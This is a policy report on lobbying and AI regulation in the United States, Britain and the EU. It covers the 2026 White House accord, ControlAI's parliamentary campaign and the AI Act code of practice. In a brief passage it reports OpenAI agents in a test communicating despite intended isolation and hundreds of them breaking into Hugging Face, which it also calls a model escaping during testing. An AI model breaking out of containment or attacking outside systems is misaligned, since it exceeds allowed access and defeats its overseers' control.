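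The records are less damning than the headline. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, and nobody has produced evidence that a funder told a fellow or adviser what to write. But the network gave one set of concerns a much better chance of reaching officials than the concerns of Raji and other critics had, and most of the officials' constituents had never heard of the network.

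### What survived the change of president

In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the 2023 executive order on AI and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress did not pass a replacement, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to share their safety test results with the government.

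The US AI Safety Institute survived in a different form. The Biden administration had created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the White House assigned CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks.

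By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI test models before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. National Law Review reports that the tests cover cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. Safety groups had been warning about these dangers, among others, but companies take part voluntarily. Testing may have lasted because officials who disliked "AI safety" could still support it for national security. Voluntary testing also suited companies better than compulsory reports.

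### The debate over testing models before release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company says can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Within weeks, the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. In late April, officials described some of their plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026).

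In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent on 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the reported plan and asked Trump to move beyond voluntary oversight led by developers. A week later, more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, called for mandatory testing and government approval in a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the signatories included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Political allies were sensible messengers for this president, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

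The draft order allowed developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release, and it ruled out any compulsory licence. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. The White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks had attended official briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan, but he told Trump that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice. Semafor reports that Musk and others also had sympathisers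 at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", so its association with safety advocates may have counted against it.

The next day, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported government safety tests of AI models before release, and 87% supported letting the government block models that threaten national security. An advocacy group had commissioned the poll, but other surveys also found wide support for regulation. This public support did not give the Institute a way to reach the president on the morning of a signing.

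Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days late. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. It keeps the ban on compulsory licensing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the order nearly identical to the leaked draft. Some in the industry had wanted the government to get only 14 days with a model, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change gave the commerce secretary a consulting role.

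The groups got neither mandatory tests nor government approval. The remaining arrangement was voluntary and already had the support of two large developers, but even they couldn't prevent the cut from 90 days to 30. CSIS reads the cut as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and those more sympathetic to the industry. Mythos explains the order better than any letter does, since it had alarmed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials before the letters arrived.

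### Evaluators and employees after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, as did METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study how AI systems behave and how to control them. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

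A campaign group could not have discovered this from public sources, because the agents' messages were on OpenAI's systems. Third-party evaluators can therefore bring officials information that almost no other outsider has. But they need the developer's cooperation. A company can refuse to share its records or limit what an evaluator may publish, and an evaluator that campaigns for strict laws may worry that it won't be invited back.

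Employees can know about a problem even earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In September, an Anthropic engineer quit and called for a pause in development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then echoed the call to slow down, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Critics suspected the executives of trying to please investors before selling shares to the public.

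So employees can affect policy through their own chief executives, who get White House meetings that campaigners do not. Employees also risk their jobs. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that fear was holding back safety work. The White House accord was signed on 29 September, before those firings. Basu's account of it does not mention "Pacing the Frontier", an initiative by company employees, and names no employee below senior management among those involved.

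### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from Palantir and AMD. Published accounts of the meeting name no advocacy group among the participants. A group may have discussed the text with a company or official beforehand, but there is no public evidence of this.

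Under the 308-word accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, including those in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording about unintended hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

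Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It leaves open the possibility of later laws. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

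Outside evaluation is the part of the accord closest to what safety groups want. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for third-party evaluators to work inside the companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to this. Safety groups and evaluators had made the idea familiar, but it probably entered the accord most directly through the developers. The outcome is hard to call either a victory for the groups or industry capture, because the companies accepted a check on themselves but avoided a binding one.

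The signatories also disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company after he and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the donation was personal.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its duties include contact with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. This is a more explicit invitation than the groups received during the spring debate. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*.

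At its first meeting, later that month, the task force decided to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on risks, including loss of control over models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the task force also promised to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates but did not discuss new laws or rules. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that another task force leader, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, before he joined the government.

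These connections do not determine what the task force will recommend. In an October interview, Kupor said that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check and enforce compliance. That would give evaluators a more secure role than the accord does, though he also argued against slowing AI development.

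On 3 December, the task force met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the following commitments.

| Part of the accord | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
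| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The White House listed only the six companies as outside participants at this meeting. Each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under public standards and legal penalties that the accord lacks. If a company misses one of these dates, an advocacy group can tell journalists, Congress or the task force, but it cannot make the company comply.

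## Britain: ministers' meetings, the safety institute and members of parliament

British government departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so it is easier to find out who meets British ministers than who meets White House officials. In January 2026, the Guardian counted 639 ministerial meetings with technology firms, including more than 100 with Google, compared with 75 with child-safety groups.

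Part of this gap may be innocent, because Google has reason to talk to ministers about data centres, tax, cybersecurity and online safety, while a child-safety charity mostly wants to discuss online safety. But a company with many reasons to meet ministers also gets many chances to bring up regulation.

### What the meeting counts leave out

Ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, the Labour government's first six months, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. Senior officials in two departments met the same companies another 47 times, so counting only ministers' meetings misses about a third of the total.

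Advisers' meetings can be even harder to find. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reports that Varun Chandra, a business adviser to then prime minister Keir Starmer, discussed regulatory changes and AI with executives from six large technology companies between October 2024 and October 2025. He also offered to help one of them meet Starmer.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps with freedom of information requests. The non-profit Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 of them to 18 public bodies to find out who had discussed "AI growth zones", areas where the government wants large data centres. The results, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), show that ministers and senior officials met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations. The few meetings with civil society took place days before the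 policy's launch, too late to change much. The government replied that it welcomes environmental groups' views.

These figures do not separate AI safety groups from other non-profits, and no published count appears to do so. Public debate about access has mostly concerned other interests. For example, Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, held 15 meetings with seven large technology companies in the first quarter of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. The Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson complained that Kyle was neglecting smaller British firms and children's safety online.

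Meeting lists also don't record what anyone said. In Inside Track's *Where is the Law?* (2026), anonymous senior staff at the British branches of large technology companies claim that their industry deliberately makes "every topic seem more complex than it needs to be" and that it promoted the idea of a trade-off between regulation and growth until politicians accepted it. The memo is anonymous, so nobody can check these claims, but they resemble the agenda-setting that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had described.

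### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

In 2023, some researchers who worried about severe AI risks gained access to the British government by working for it. The government needed people who could test advanced models, and many people with that expertise were already worried about what the tests might find. That spring, Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million body that it soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had begun warning about the technology's dangers. The taskforce also worked with non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety and the evaluator now called METR.

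That November, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several developers agreed to let governments test their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

Severe risk gained a place in the discussions at Bletchley, and the chief executives of the large developers attended, but not every outside group was included. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

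The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government also said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. It is large for a body of its kind. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

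The institute has expertise and money but no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Even if a British law required companies to cooperate, the US government could still prevent them from doing so. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

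The institute has helped campaigners by giving officials a second opinion on developers' claims, but it has also hindered them, because ministers can cite the voluntary tests already taking place as a reason to put off legislation.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), worked more slowly, through parliament. It emailed members it did not know, offered to brief them on the risk of human extinction, and then asked them to sign a public statement. It also built an online tool that helps people write to their representatives.

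ControlAI's own pages date its first briefings to September or November 2024, while *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* dates its cold approaches from that December. That evaluation, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies partly on ControlAI's data. By mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, according to her account in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Nearly a third of them sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and so could not vote on a bill at Westminster.

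ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives a later total of 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 in person, and only staff attended the other 14. That turnout is an achievement for a small group that had no existing relationship with most of the politicians. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, which implies between 50 and 60 of the 650 MPs.

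The statement was easier to sign than the group's warnings about extinction might suggest. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could support that request by quoting the party's own manifesto. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister.

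ControlAI reported 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, but the group had held only a little over 160 meetings, so a large share of the people it met probably signed. The briefings may not have changed their minds, since a politician who accepts a meeting about AI and extinction may already be worried. Unlike Zelizer's study of veterans' bills, ControlAI's campaign has no comparison group.

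The effect of public pressure is just as hard to isolate. ControlAI credits the signatures partly to thousands of messages from the public, but it cannot know how many recipients would have signed without them. The group also had help inside parliament. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign.

ControlAI's demands have reached the debating chamber. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and work towards an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These requests closely match ControlAI's, and the group acknowledges that it advises on debates. But the peer told the house that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, so ControlAI may have given a long-time supporter of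 the cause a better occasion to speak.

### The kill-switch amendment and the superintelligence bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel became ControlAI's most useful ally. He signed its statement and argued in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) that Britain should outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and make the AI Security Institute the regulator. ControlAI then worked with him on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks.

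The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. More than ten MPs supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI also lists as a supporter, later proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords.

The government refused. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, it said that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. The article, written by a software executive, adds that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a shutdown could do more damage than the incident. These are good reasons to use such a power rarely, but they are less convincing as reasons not to have it, because the amendment was for emergencies in which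 leaving the systems on might do more damage than shutting them down.

Ministers had not completely rejected emergency powers. In early September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and had earlier presented a draft bill to the prime minister's office. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or sideline the responsible human authorities, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains. The government would also have to monitor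 and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help build such a system.

This definition does not require measuring intelligence, but it would be hard to apply in advance. A regulator would need to know whether a model could defeat human control before anyone had seen it do so, and developers disagree about how to test for that.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, to support the bill. They also asked him to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter had far fewer signatories than ControlAI's earlier statement, perhaps because it asked for a ban and not just regulation,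 or because ControlAI had only days to collect names.

Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but does not guarantee the bill time for debate. The bill's next stage was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would get little further without government support. ControlAI wrote the draft bill but has not changed the law.

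Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill that September. The recommendation supports one of ControlAI's aims, but there is no public evidence that the group prompted it. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, so parliamentarians had ample reason to worry about AI even without a briefing.

### The missing law on frontier AI

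Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, contained a weaker commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". People expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

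Ministers have given several reasons for the delay. In December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about superintelligence and said that there was debate and uncertainty around it, but that the possibility must be taken seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, an MP asked why the government still relied on voluntary commitments, and the minister replied that existing regulations apply to AI "at the point of use", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. In August, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped giving enough protection.

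Rules at the point of use cover a bank or hospital that deploys an AI system, but they do little about a model that escapes during testing, before it has any users, as happened at OpenAI in July. Sobel blamed the delay on "competing priorities". Economic growth was probably one of them, because the government was trying to attract AI investment from the companies the bill would have regulated. No published document shows that a developer asked ministers to drop the bill.

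The government changed course a little in October, when Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced changes to the cyber bill to deal with loss of control over AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the announcement included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

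A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The government would consult industry and then set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an act, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment gives ministers. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it gives them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish companies that refuse. She warns that companies might hold back products, and cites research that they had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the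 time, so those delays must have had other causes.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller works for a company that monitors AI agents and would like stricter rules, but his account fits the government's stated purpose better than Smith's. The secondary legislation could still bring the law closer to either account.

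Miller adds that people widely see the Hugging Face attack as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. ControlAI had helped raise the issue of AI emergencies in the debate on the bill, which may have made the change easier. But ministers did not adopt the shutdown power it wanted.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he would make it the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. He proposed a "Manchester compact" with four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

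The signatories of the September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency this way, but they wanted a ban on superintelligence, while the compact would aim only to keep AI under human control. Burnham said his concern came from the AI Security Institute's assessment and a recent AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He had also talked to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about the risks and what governments should do.

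## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

Unlike Britain and the US federal government, the European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, that covers the most capable AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the legal term for models that people can use for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The first draft of the Act had no such rules. Advocacy groups and developers argued over them while legislators negotiated the Act, again while experts wrote a code of practice on how to comply, and again when the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

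### The gap in the first draft

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on them. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as those in hiring and policing, and left most of the rest unregulated.

According to the Mozilla Foundation, the draft effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several requirements, because a system designed without a specific use automatically fell outside the high-risk category. A firm that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have to comply, even though it might know little about how the developer had trained the model.

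The Future of Life Institute argued against this gap before ChatGPT's release. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), the institute's May 2022 position paper argued that the Act should cover general-purpose software by default, because such software can spread to new uses much faster than the EU can pass laws. The paper also appealed to European businesses, arguing that developers would then share a responsibility that would otherwise fall only on EU companies. The Future of Life Institute (2022) later cited ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, which had argued that leaving these systems out could itself stifle innovation.

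That October, the Institute published an open letter with ten civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now. They wanted the Act to divide duties between developers and users according to their control, resources and capabilities, as Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes. The digital rights groups and the Institute worried about different harms, but they could all support making developers responsible for their models. The following spring, researchers from the AI Now Institute and elsewhere made a similar case in a policy brief that 57 others signed.

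### What the developers asked for

OpenAI wanted the Act's high-risk category to stay narrow. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs its lobbying from Commission records. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed text and image generators as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work.

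The version of the Act that Parliament adopted in June 2023 left out that amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed substantially since then. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference by itself.

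The lobbying peaked in March 2023, when Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings about AI that month, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. They reported 277 between January and mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society.

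Senior Commission officials' meetings were even more one-sided. Of their 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The technology sector's annual EU lobbying budgets also grew, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. The campaign group classified the meetings itself. Its counts, like the British figures, do not separate AI safety groups from the rest of civil society.

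The legislators' texts changed considerably over these two years.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | No rules of their own; outside the high-risk category unless designed for a high-risk use |
| Council position, late 2022 | Some high-risk duties would apply, with the Commission settling the details later |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Not high-risk by default, but developers of "foundation models" must address foreseeable risks; generative models also need labels and a summary of copyrighted training data |
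| Final Act, 2024 | All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise training data; those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce it |

During the final negotiations, large companies could suggest more detailed changes than most non-profits could. Meta sent governments a 134-page table setting out the three institutions' texts side by side, with a fourth column for its own wording. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. The US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The Future of Life Institute (2023), by contrast, asked for third-party assessments.

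Microsoft also seems to have known more about the negotiations than the public did. On 13 October 2023, it sent governments a paper arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models.

### Mistral and three governments

Opposition from European governments nearly defeated the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks, and France hoped it would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. That summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels, with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). O wrote that Parliament's rules would in practice prohibit European large language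 models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies complained about compliance costs.

The French government called the proposed duties too strict. Germany, home of the AI start-up Aleph Alpha, moved towards the French position. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Ministers who wanted a national AI industry may not have needed much persuading, but Mistral, unlike any advocacy group, could offer them the prospect of one.

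Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks, and it kept binding rules. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the duties severely weakened because legislators left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

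The Act covers general-purpose models, which was the Future of Life Institute's main request. Members of Parliament were already debating these models in the summer of 2022, so the Institute's early papers may have helped to put them on the agenda. But legislators would probably have had to deal with them anyway after ChatGPT's release. On outside assessment, the Act is closer to Microsoft's request than to the Institute's, because it mentions independent testing only as an option.

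### How the code was drafted

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or who should run them. The code of practice fills in these details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a researcher known for his warnings about AI who had also advised Britain's taskforce, chaired the group on technical measures. He took part as an independent expert, not for a campaign, but he helped write the text that lobbyists were trying to change.

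Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included companies, civil society organisations, copyright holders and academics. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March 2025, and participants could comment in working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly for them.

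Small organisations struggled to keep up with the drafts. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that significant changes were likely and that they might not yet have worked on the passages they had left unchanged. A non-profit with one person working on the code therefore had to reread the whole code with each new draft.

### The charge of privileged access

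In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German watchdog LobbyControl accused the Commission of favouring developers. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the developers' workshops. Sources told the investigators that other participants never received the minutes, although officials had promised to share them.

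Most participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for the questions they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society organisations got their own workshop after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

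*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of separate workshops. The chairs do not appear to have answered the charge of favouring directly. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they invited feedback through a survey and promoted a website that explained the text to participants and observers. The website may have helped people understand the draft, but it could not replace time with the people writing it.

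The workshops had a practical justification, because the chairs needed to know how companies test their models and what a new duty would involve. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the process a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, but most of those participants could not discuss the draft with the chairs in a small group.

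The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had several large technology companies as paying members. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly organised meetings, but they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, so bias there could have mattered. Nobody has produced evidence that they distorted the comments.

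In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. Some civil society organisations had already lost patience with the process. Reporters Without Borders left, but others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them, although they knew their presence could help legitimise it.

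### External evaluation

In the first draft, the chairs asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or third-party evaluators could carry out the tests. The Decoder noted that the Act did not provide for external audits. The draft revived an idea that the Future of Life Institute had supported in 2023, though there is no public evidence that the chairs took it from the Institute.

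Developers resisted external assessment, and the third draft contained large exceptions. A company could avoid assessment if it had enough expertise of its own or if its model was "similarly safe" to another. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that this gave companies a lot of room to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thought the safeguards were much weaker than in the first draft, but it welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder to opt out of external assessment. Some industry bodies still called the assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

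The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept external evaluation as the default, with two exemptions. One still covers models that are similarly safe. The other applies when a company has looked for a qualified independent evaluator and failed to find one, so having its own experts is no longer enough to exempt it.

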